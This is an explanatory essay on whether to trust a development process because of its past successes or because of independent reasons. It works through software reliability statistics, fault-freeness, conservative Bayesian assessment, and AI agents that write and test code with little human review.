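# Trusting a development process: past success versus independent reasons

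## What are the two grounds for trusting a development process?

A development process is the people, tools, methods and checks that turn a goal into a finished product, such as a bridge, a drug or a program. Most people who depend on the product, and often even the experts, cannot examine it in full, so they rely on the process instead. One ground for trusting the process is that it has worked before. The other is a separate reason to think it reliable, such as an understanding of how it works. In ordinary engineering the two grounds mostly occur together, and few people need to distinguish them. The difference matters in practice when AI systems write, test and release software, because such a process can accumulate successes faster than anyone learns why it succeeds.

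### Two suppliers

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant needs control software for two valves. If both valves open at once, the wrong liquids mix and a tank may burst. Two firms offer to write the software.

The first firm has delivered control software a hundred times, to plants of various kinds, and no customer has had trouble with it. Its engineers cannot explain why. They have habits, a few senior people everyone consults, and an old test bench, and they disagree about which of these keeps the dangerous faults out. The second firm has delivered nothing yet. It writes every controller in a restricted language that allows only a few states. A separate program then checks every state and every input, and rejects any controller that could open both valves together. The firm can take the owner through the argument step by step, and the owner can hire an outsider to repeat the check.

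The owner trusts the first firm because past products of its process have worked, which is a track-record ground. The second firm offers an independent ground, a reason to think its process is reliable that does not depend on its past successes. Such a reason can come from knowing how the process works or from a separate check.

Safety engineers use a different division that is easy to confuse with this one, between evidence about a product and evidence about the process that built it. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes certification as the scrutiny of an argument that leads from evidence to claims about safety. Product evidence includes tests and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property). Process evidence includes the developers' qualifications and their adherence to coding standards. This division does not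 match the two grounds. When the second firm checks the owner's own controller, the result is product evidence. Its account of why no controller can leave the building without that check is process evidence, and neither depends on a record. The first firm's hundred deliveries are also product evidence, but about a hundred other products. The owner has to use them to judge the process, and then use that judgment to predict how a controller that nobody has used will perform.

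In a factory, past success is usually a sound reason to trust a process. Statistical quality control assumes that a sample of products measures the process, and that the process determines the quality of the rest. The U.S. National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that in software the link between process and quality is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Software engineers rarely make the same thing twice, so evidence about one system rarely applies to another, and an organization with an excellent process can still produce a seriously flawed program.

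This weakens the first firm's case, and it would also weaken the second's if that firm had only a good account of its method. The National Research Council would not accept a claim that software is dependable based only on how its makers built it. The second firm's case holds up because its process ends in a check on the actual controller. The argument still needs some process evidence, because someone must show that the program running in the plant is the one that passed.

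The second firm's proof also doesn't guard against mistakes in working out what the system should do. According to the National Research Council, these mistakes cause by far the largest class of software problems, while coding errors cause only a tiny proportion of failures. If the owner forgets to mention that a drain valve matters too, the proof about the other two doesn't help, but a firm with a hundred past deliveries may have learned to ask about it.

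### Reliability, evidence and the decision to rely

People often confuse three questions, partly because they use the word "trust" for all of them. The first is whether a process is reliable, which is a fact about the process itself. The second is whether the plant owner has good evidence of that reliability, which depends on the owner's situation. The third is whether the owner should sign the contract, which also depends on things such as the price, the deadline and the damage a burst tank would do.

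Philosophers have terms for the first two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Each can occur without the other. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a case of forged performance reports. Someone who reads the reports in good faith has justified trust in a party that does not deserve it. Someone else may trust the right amount by luck, with no evidence. The plant owner could be in either position. The first firm's hundred jobs may all have been easy, so the owner could end up with a bad controller even though the record is genuine.

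Deciding whether to rely on a process is separate from judging the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes truth-directed from end-directed rationality, using the example of an emergency room patient who trusts the doctors because doing so keeps the patient calm. That trust may be sensible, but it adds no evidence about the doctors. Similarly, if the old controller is failing and only the first firm can deliver this month, hiring that firm may be the owner's best option even though the evidence for it is no stronger than before. A manual shut-off valve upstream of the tank would also make it easier to accept weak evidence.

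Baltes and colleagues found that software engineering articles rarely define trust, and that some equate it with how often developers accept an AI coding tool's output. But developers also accept code because they are short of time, and many use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. The acceptance rate is therefore better evidence of what developers find worthwhile than of how reliable the tool is. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties of the system that would justify that trust.

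Most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance. Annette Baier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. A broken alarm clock, for example, can only disappoint its owner. A development process is mostly like the clock, although people within it could betray a customer. For the plant owner, trusting a process means relying on it in the expectation that its products will be sound. This thinner sense of trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal. It also suits engineering because monitoring is a large part of why anyone trusts an engineering process, whereas constant monitoring between friends tends to show a lack of trust.

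### The labels

The track-record ground is also called "instrumental", and the independent ground "epistemic". A person who trusts a process on instrumental grounds judges it by its results, as one might judge a tool, without considering how it achieves them. A record of success is still evidence, sometimes very good evidence, though the word "instrumental" can suggest otherwise. An epistemic ground is a reason for belief that would still hold if the process had no history.

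Other writers use "instrumental" and "epistemic" differently, and the plainer names avoid most of the confusion. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's trust in AI, defines instrumental trust as an assessment of a system's reliability, competence and performance. Its opposite is relational trust, which grows out of emotional vulnerability and mutual responsiveness. In that sense, the plant owner would have instrumental trust in whichever firm won the contract. Tech Policy Press' *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies* describes epistemic trust as relying on other people's knowledge or expertise and expecting them to be truthful. By that definition, taking the first firm's word for its hundred deliveries would count as epistemic trust, even though the deliveries themselves are a track record.

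### Four combinations

A process can have both grounds behind it, either one alone, or neither.

Aircraft software has both a record of success and independent reasons to expect it, though the reasons are less complete than the record. Under DO-178B, the guidelines in force for most of the 1990s and 2000s, developers of the most critical software had to meet 66 objectives covering such things as plans, reviews and tests, and people independent of the development team had to carry out some of the work. When Rushby assessed the results, no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. (The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down, came later.) One reason to expect good results is that the industry investigates its accidents and writes the lessons into later standards. Another is that passenger aircraft resemble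 one another and change slowly. However, Rushby thought that factors outside the guidelines, such as the experience and conservatism of the firms, might be partly responsible for the record. The National Research Council suspected that much of the benefit came from the safety culture that the strict rules induced.

A process can have a record of success without independent reasons to trust it. Suppose a workshop hardens steel springs by a recipe older than anyone who works there. The springs last, and nobody dares to leave out the second heating, but nobody has studied why the recipe calls for it.

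A new firm's first footbridge is the reverse case. The firm has no past bridges, but its engineers have calculated the loads, a laboratory has tested the steel and an outside inspector has X-rayed the welds. Beam theory has a long history of success, but that history comes from other people's bridges, so it does not count as the firm's own record.

A maintenance crew has neither ground if it replaces a broken pipe bracket with one bent from scrap, without doing a calculation or having tried it before. The bracket may still hold for twenty years, since a lack of evidence does not make it unreliable. Using it until the proper part arrives on Monday may even be reasonable if a leak would only wet the floor.

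The spring workshop and the footbridge firm are the difficult cases because each would have to persuade a cautious customer with only one of the two usual grounds. How far one can extrapolate from a run of successes is partly a statistical question. Whether any record can support a prediction without a reason behind it is an old dispute about induction.

### How much of the work AI does

"AI-driven development" covers anything from a model that finishes a programmer's line of code to a group of AI agents that design, build and test a product. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, draws its main distinction between assistants and agentic systems. An assistant only responds to explicit prompts, while an agentic system breaks a goal into tasks, keeps a memory of the work and can carry out whole phases of development with little human intervention.

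Where a company stands on this range depends more on what people still do than on how much of its code AI writes. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), but engineers still had to approve that code. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming, which follows the human role. The person first reviews every line the AI writes, then becomes a full-time reviewer, then something like the manager of a team of agents. At the last level, the "dark factory", nobody looks at the code.

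At least one company works that way. At StrongDM, which makes security software, a team of three follows the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*). Agents write the programs. The team tests the programs against descriptions of what a user would want to do, and against working imitations of services such as Slack that agents also built. The descriptions are often stored outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot see them. The team measures success by the fraction of test runs that would probably satisfy a user.

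When the human role changes, a careful person needs different evidence, even if the product stays the same. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers one small correction to a program. If a developer reads the correction before accepting it, the main question is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and the developer can catch any problem. If an agent commits the same correction without review, nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the program fails in use, so it also matters how bad that failure would be and whether the agent will behave consistently the next time.

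*Soei* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents by defining five levels of autonomy and the evidence required for each. At the lowest level, the agent only proposes code, a person applies every change, and no evidence is required. At the highest, the agent merges and deploys software by itself while people set the policy and review the audit. This level requires, among other things, a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that others can replay. An agent gains a level through its scores on a fixed set of test tasks, and loses it automatically if later results get worse, for instance after an upgrade to the underlying model. The scheme combines the two grounds, since the scores are a track record and the signed records and logs give outsiders something to check apart from the scores.

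Reading everything closely becomes harder as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all that their agents produce. Aleti and colleagues conclude that developers cannot inspect everything and should look at selected evidence of whether the work deserves reliance, including evidence about the process, such as how the agent planned the work and used its tools. That process may be long, with one agent's requirements feeding another's design and a third agent's code. V and colleagues compare this with the computer scientist Ken Thompson's point about compilers, the programs that translate source code into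 a form a machine can run. Anyone who runs the translated program also relies on a chain of tools that they cannot directly inspect.

A customer who asks how such software was built may learn little from an honest answer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary on StrongDM, says the likely reply is that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against replicas of the customer's services, and the scores passed the threshold. The commentary adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient score. The scores are a kind of track record, though mostly of simulated use. The description of the agents and their tests becomes an independent ground only if someone can show why that arrangement keeps the relevant faults out. Until then, the customer is in roughly the same position as the plant owner with the first firm, and faces the same question of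 when one ground can substitute for the other.

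## How much can a record of success show, and what do independent reasons add?

The first firm in the valve example has made a hundred deliveries without a complaint. Suppose each job had the same unknown chance q of causing trouble, independently of the others. The chance of a hundred clean jobs is then (1 − q)^100. At q = 10%, this is about 1 in 38,000, so the owner can dismiss a rate that high. At q = 1%, it is 37%, so the firm may well supply one bad controller for every hundred customers and still have this record.

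### The rule of three

Statisticians often draw the line at one in twenty. They look for the failure rate at which a clean run of n trials would have only a 5% chance of happening, and they reject every higher rate. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, which leaves

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n, so the first firm's hundred jobs give a bound of about 3%. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure during the run raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

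The "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate the probability that the rate is below the bound, the owner needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how likely each failure rate seemed before the trials) and updates it on the results.

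Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the next s hours will also be free of failure is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand, but only a 10% chance of getting through the next nine thousand. The observer is also 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t, so the two calculations give the same number, although the number means something different in each.

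Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer again began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 11/12 after ten projects and 101/102 after a hundred. By "success" they mean that the product meets its reliability requirement. The first firm's customers can't confirm this, because they know only that nothing went wrong while they were using the software. A controller with a fault that appears once in a thousand years would look like a success to them.

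### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this from a record alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target is not excessive, because even at that rate, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system is only one of many on board. That fleet would fly roughly a hundred million hours, so the record would have to cover the working lives of thirty such fleets.

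Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, reached the same conclusion by considering how long testing would take. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that ten copies of the system running at once would take about 114,000 years to produce the first failure. Ten thousand copies would take 114 years, but these systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought test budgets would rarely cover more than ten.

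Testing remains impractical even if faults are fixed as they are found. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed six bugs from a program. Its failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first removal and below 0.001 after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 removals, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years to find, because testing reveals the common faults early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failure.

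By these calculations, some systems can still be tested enough. Butler and Finelli's figures fall to 16 days of testing for a program that receives one input a month, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed numerical limit for all software. What can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They still thought some requirements were so demanding that no one could credibly claim a system met them before it had been in use.

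Butler and Finelli also argued that no feasible experiment can establish that a particular design method produces very reliable systems. Someone comparing two methods can learn which gives better results among moderately reliable products, but must then extrapolate to very reliable ones or argue on grounds other than experiment.

### What fault-freeness adds

Software does not wear out, so a program with no fault that could cause a given failure will never fail in that way, however long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) built a theory of certification on this in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They observed that much of the work of assuring critical software consists of examining requirements and code, which can make people more confident that there are no faults but cannot measure how often the program fails.

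Let p be the probability of fault-freeness, meaning how confident an assessor is that the product contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. Let q be the chance of failure on each demand if such a fault exists. (A demand is one occasion on which the product has to act, such as a flight or an emergency shutdown.) With probability p the product has no fault and survives every demand. With probability 1 − p it has one, and it survives n independent demands with probability (1 − q)^n. Adding the two cases gives

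chance of surviving n demands = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but p does not change, so the predicted chance of survival never falls below p. If p = 0.90 and q = 1/1,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is about 94%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is 90%, where it stays for a million or a billion. By contrast, a product that certainly has such a fault has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 demands and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

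*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) shows why confidence that a product is fault-free is useful over the product's lifetime. To be 99% confident of no failures in 100 demands, an assessor needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. For 1,000 demands the rate must be about 1 in 100,000, and for 10,000 demands about 1 in a million. An assessor who is 99% confident that the product is fault-free can be just as confident that it won't fail over any number of demands.

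A value for p is hard to justify. The second valve firm's exhaustive check supports a high p, but the owner must also allow for a mistake in the checking program and for the forgotten drain valve. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest two ways to support a value. An assessor could point to similar earlier products of the same process that seem to have been fault-free, or could combine the number of faults expected before verification with the share that verification usually catches. Both methods rely on past experience, and nobody can be certain that an earlier product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without giving cause for doubt.

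Zhao and colleagues consider all the programs that a development process might produce for a given job, and p is the chance that the process delivers a perfect one. This differs from a failure rate, which describes how one program behaves across many demands. To estimate p, it is therefore much better to examine many programs from the same process than to run one program a million times.

Engineers disagree about whether to quantify this uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think doing so wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. They answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that people who disagree about which practices give better assurance need a common way to compare them. They also concede that the data are poor. As of 2011, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of a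 program later turned out to be false. A p of 0.99 may therefore rest on little more than professional judgement, and the floor is only as reliable as that judgement.

### What a clean record does to p

Successful use should also change p. If a product has survived n demands, the survival is certain on the hypothesis that it is fault-free and has probability (1 − q)^n on the hypothesis that it has a fault. Bayes' rule then gives

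new p = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

With p = 0.90 and q = 1/1,000, a thousand clean demands raise p to about 0.96. If the fault would cause a failure only once in 100,000 demands, the same record raises p only to 0.901. A program with such a fault would pass a thousand demands 99% of the time, so passing them is hardly evidence against the fault.

| Clean demands | p, if a fault would fail 1 in 1,000 | p, if a fault would fail 1 in 100,000 |
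|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999 | 0.961 |

A record of success is little evidence against a fault until the number of demands approaches 1/q. This matters because the faults that survive a careful process tend to be ones that are rarely triggered. If the second firm runs its controller a thousand times on a test bench, it will learn whether the controller has a gross defect, but very little about how it handles an unusual combination of inputs that comes up once in ten years.

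### Planning for the worst fault

In practice nobody knows q. An assessor could supply a complete prior for q, but experts have little basis for one. When a record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on that prior. Strigini and Povyakalo note that the people with a demonstrated talent for judging probabilities are weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers, who quickly learn whether they were right. An expert in critical software gets feedback on few products and seldom learns the true failure rate of a good one.

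*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started a line of work that avoids this problem, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors fit such a statement. The assessor finds the one that, combined with the record, gives the most pessimistic conclusion, and reports that conclusion.

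Strigini and Povyakalo applied the method to an assessor who will commit only to p, the probability that the system is fault-free. The most damaging value of q, the rate at which a fault would cause failures, is in the middle of the range, because a fault that causes failures often would have shown up already, and one that almost never does will do little harm later. In their example, a fleet of cars has used a safety system for a year without failure, and the assessor had given the system only a 50% chance of being fault-free beforehand. Even with the worst possible q, a fleet of the same size has a more than 80% chance of another year without failure. With p = 0.9, the chance is above 95%.

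Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion had even odds in the same position. The record is equally long in both cases, so the difference comes from the 50% belief in fault-freeness. This comparison is the clearest measure of what independent reasons add. It probably understates their value, because the even odds come from one particular prior, while the 80% holds for even the worst prior consistent with that belief.

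An assessor who uses this method gets no guarantee from a clean record of any length without first committing to some chance that the system is fault-free, or to some other limit on its failure rate. The reason for that commitment has to come from outside the record.

Over a long enough horizon, the record adds almost nothing to the prediction, even when p is high. Suppose p is 0.9 and the product has completed 1,000 flights without failure. The worst-case chance of no failure is about 97% for the next 1,000 flights, 93% for the next 9,000 and barely over 90% for the next hundred million. Over that many flights, the worst case is a fault too rare for the first 1,000 to have revealed anything about it, so the prediction falls back almost to p. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds a similar pattern for assessors who state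 more detailed beliefs. As the horizon lengthens, the conservative prediction falls to the lowest probability of fault-freeness consistent with those beliefs and the record.

### Confidence in stages

Rushby and colleagues thought this explained how regulators can approve a new aircraft. A successful type may make a hundred million flights or more in its lifetime, and flight tests before approval may amount to a thousand. No plausible statistical argument can use those tests to predict safety over the whole lifetime. But at approval, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the new type are flying. If those months pass without failure, the longer record can support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet. This is staged confidence, in which safe use at each step supports a somewhat larger next step.

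Staging limits how much is at risk when a fault appears, but it does not make the product any better. If p is 0.9 at the start, there is still a 10% chance that the aircraft carries a fault, which may appear at any stage. Suppose the fault causes an accident once in 10,000 flights, and it takes a week after the first accident to ground the fleet. A fleet making 25,000 flights a week would have, on average, two or three more accidents in that week, while a fleet making 250 would have about one chance in forty of a second accident. The benefit depends on someone noticing the first failure and being willing to stop.

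Staging also does not remove the need for p, the probability that the system is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics with a 90% chance of being fault-free, which nominally meets the aviation requirement that catastrophic failure be "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the aircraft type. But nobody would accept the aircraft if the remaining 10% included a fault that caused failure on one flight in a hundred. A modest number of test flights can rule out a fault that bad. Such tests cover the early period and gross faults, but no test can cover the long run, so confidence in it has to come from the analysis behind p.

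Researchers have applied the same scheme to self-driving cars, tying each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction over a limited "confidence horizon", as Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Salako and Muhammad also examined the records such a scheme relies on, using the case of a monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or intervenes. They found that if the log shows only that the monitor failed, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

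### When the trials are not independent

Everything so far assumes that the demands are independent, but failures can cluster. A car that drives into fog may make several mistakes in a row, and a program that corrupts its memory on one input may keep failing afterwards. Successes can cluster too, because the tests may all happen to be easy, or the test oracle (the program or person that decides whether each answer is right) may miss a whole class of wrong answers.

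Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked how much a small doubt that test results are independent matters. They used a model with one additional quantity, the probability that one failure follows another. In their example, assessors wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a target used for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, and suspected with 5% probability that the test results were positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulated, the assessors' conservative confidence that the target was met at first rose much as it would have under independence, but then peaked and declined towards zero.

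A successful test thus ends up lowering confidence, because of how a very long clean run bears on two possible explanations. One is that the software meets its target, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the tests are independent. It would then pass a million tests in a row about once in 22,000 attempts. The other is that the software misses its target, with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000, but the tests are so alike that it will pass either all of them or none. It would then pass all million with probability 0.9999. The longer the run, the more it favours the second explanation.

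A third explanation is that the software has no faults. Fault-free software is certain to pass any number of tests, so a clean record supports this explanation as strongly as the pessimistic one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if the assessor gives this possibility some weight from the start, the clean record can no longer undermine confidence, which instead rises to a limit. For an assessor who starts 70% sure that the software is fault-free and 5% suspicious of the tests, their formula puts the limit at about 93%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise confidence past that limit, because every test would succeed under both remaining explanations, so the assessor has to examine the tests themselves.

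Even a slight doubt about independence can greatly weaken what a record of success shows. Salako and Zhao considered 100,000 clean tests of software that might meet a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 but could not be perfect. Assuming independence, the assessor could be 99% confident of a failure rate below about 1 in 21,000. A 0.35% suspicion that the tests were correlated raised that 99% bound to 1 in 10. These are worst-case figures, so they show how little the record can guarantee to a sceptic, and a reasonable person may well believe that the software is far better. Still, the rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, and a long record cannot by itself establish that they are.

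A few isolated failures can help because they show that the tests can fail, which rules out the most extreme form of the pessimistic explanation. Enough successes afterwards can bring confidence close to certainty, but this requires a much longer test.

Cheap computing has made this problem more pressing. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers could by then simulate far more test cases than in 1993, so the main limit had often become doubts about the test equipment and the oracle rather than the number of tests.

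Fault-freeness is also not a realistic possibility for every system. Salako and Zhao consider it plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but rule it out for self-driving car software, which relies on imperfect machine learning for a complicated task. A carmaker can try to make it plausible for part of the car by adding a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Zhao and colleagues recommended in 2020 that assessors combine evidence about such subsystems with the driving record.

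### When conditions change

A record of success also depends on the conditions in which it was achieved. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. People have tended either to apply the whole record to the new environment or to disregard it entirely.

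*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an intermediate case, in which a self-driving car has spent the winter in a city and will spend the summer there with the same software and on the same roads. The paper measures the car's record in scenarios, each a short sequence of traffic events. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor has reason to be 90% confident that the car will be no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the chance of failure per scenario is below 1 in 10,000, and wants to show that in summer it is below 1 in 1,000.

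After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the conservative confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would have. Each further winter scenario would add less, because confidence approaches a limit that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs.

The rate of about eight to one depends on the assumptions in this example. The old record lost much of its value even though the car was moving to easier conditions. It counted in summer at all only because the assessor had an independent reason, the weather and traffic data showing that summer conditions were easier. The calculation also assumed that the car's software stayed the same. If the software had been updated in the spring, the assessor would have needed a further argument that the new version was no worse than the old.

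A single overall record can hide differences of this kind even when nothing changes. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the failure probability separately for each type of driving situation, so that a million easy miles do not hide how few were driven in the rain. It accepts that mileage alone cannot demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, a car would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as the average American driver in 2013, when there was roughly one death per 92 million miles driven. Splitting the record by situation makes each estimate more relevant but bases it on fewer miles.

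### The price of a failure

The number of clean operations needed grows in direct proportion to the cost of a failure. Suppose the plant owner will accept an expected loss of one dollar each time the valves operate. If the worst outcome is a wet floor that costs $500 to clean up, the failure rate must be below 1 in 500, and the rule of three requires 1,500 clean operations. At ten operations a day, that takes five months. If the worst outcome is a burst tank that costs $50 million, the owner needs 150 million clean operations, which would take about 41,000 years.

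A track record is enough when the worst outcome is a wet floor, and the owner need not care why the software works. It would be foolish to wait for a track record when the tank could burst. How dependable a new product must be also depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

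Where failure would be serious, engineers often try to avoid needing such a reliable program. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate safety systems for the rest of the reliability they needed. Testing can feasibly produce a record that supports a failure rate of one in 10,000, since the rule of three requires 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, and 99% confidence requires 46,000.

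A second safety system can let assessors combine a record of success with independent reasons for trust. Zhao and colleagues describe a reactor with two shutdown systems, either of which is sufficient. One is complicated, and testing has shown that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The other is so simple that assessors think there is only one chance in a hundred that it contains any fault. They can multiply the first system's failure rate by the chance that the second is imperfect, which means the pair fails at most once in a million demands. To show this from a record alone, the operators would need three million demands without a failure. The calculation holds even if an imperfect second system would fail every time the first did. It requires a weaker assumption about how the systems are related than multiplying two failure rates would. Multiplying failure rates would be wrong here,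 because a demand that defeats one system may be difficult for the other too.

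## Does a record need reasons behind it, and do reasons rest on records?

A failure-free record supports a long-range prediction only if the assessor starts with some belief that doesn't come from the record, such as that there is some chance the product has no faults. Philosophers call the more general difficulty of justifying predictions from past cases the problem of induction, and usually credit it to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

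Suppose the plant owner reasons that the first firm's hundred controllers worked, so the next one will too. This isn't a deduction, because a bad controller could follow a hundred good ones without contradiction. Adding that firms with long clean records have usually kept doing good work doesn't help, because that is another record, and predicting from it takes the same step the owner is trying to defend. If the owner defends the step with some other rule of inference, that rule needs justifying too. The owner can argue in a circle or keep giving justifications forever.

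Hume's argument doesn't help the owner choose a supplier, because it counts equally against every prediction from experience, including the prediction that the floor will hold. The owner needs to know why some records are better guides than others.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists rely on the inference about bismuth after measuring a few samples, but the one about wax is weak. More samples would not necessarily help, since testing a thousand candles from one factory would not show the melting point of beeswax.

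Norton explains the difference by the fact that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Requiring samples to come from something uniform would not save a general rule, because nobody can define "uniform" in general without either mentioning facts like these or making it mean "whatever the rule works for". Norton concludes that there are no universal rules of induction, and that particular facts in each field justify particular predictions.

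On this view, two records of the same length can deserve very different weight. A sample of bolts is evidence about the rest of the batch because one machine made them all from the same steel. Similarly, the first firm's hundred controllers support a prediction about the next one only if whatever keeps dangerous faults out stays the same from job to job. The firm's engineers disagree about what that is. If it is one senior engineer's habit of rereading the valve logic before delivery, the record stops being a good guide when that engineer retires, even though the record itself hasn't changed.

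Norton holds that the licensing fact justifies a prediction whether or not the person making it knows the fact. The spring workshop may therefore be right to expect its next batch to last, if the old recipe works because of some constant property of the steel. Knowing the fact still helps, because the workshop can then find out whether this year's steel is the same as last year's and, if it isn't, will know what to test. It is hard to see how anyone would investigate a general rule that clean records tend to continue. Norton describes relying on the fact as moving the risk out of the rule and into the fact, where people can assess and reduce it.

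Norton extends the point to Bayesian methods, since the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule also depend on facts about the case. He finds it curious that a prior formed before any evidence should determine how all later evidence changes beliefs.

Some critics think Norton gives facts too large a role. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the central disputes about induction are over what standards and aims it should have. Two plant owners could agree on every fact about a supplier and still disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's objection that some predictions seem rational even though the person making them has no background knowledge of local facts. Someone who finds an unfamiliar device and sees it work a thousand times will reasonably expect it to work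 again. Norton could reply that this person does know something relevant, namely that devices seldom change much between uses.

### Which past cases count

To predict from a record, someone also has to decide which past cases are relevantly like the next one. These cases form the reference class. Suppose a third firm has delivered 100 controllers, of which 90 worked. Its Leeds office will now fill an order from a plant with a steam line.

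| Past jobs counted | Number | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 100 | 90 |
| Jobs with a steam line | 10 | 4 |
| Jobs by the Leeds office | 30 | 30 |
| Steam-line jobs by the Leeds office | 2 | 2 |

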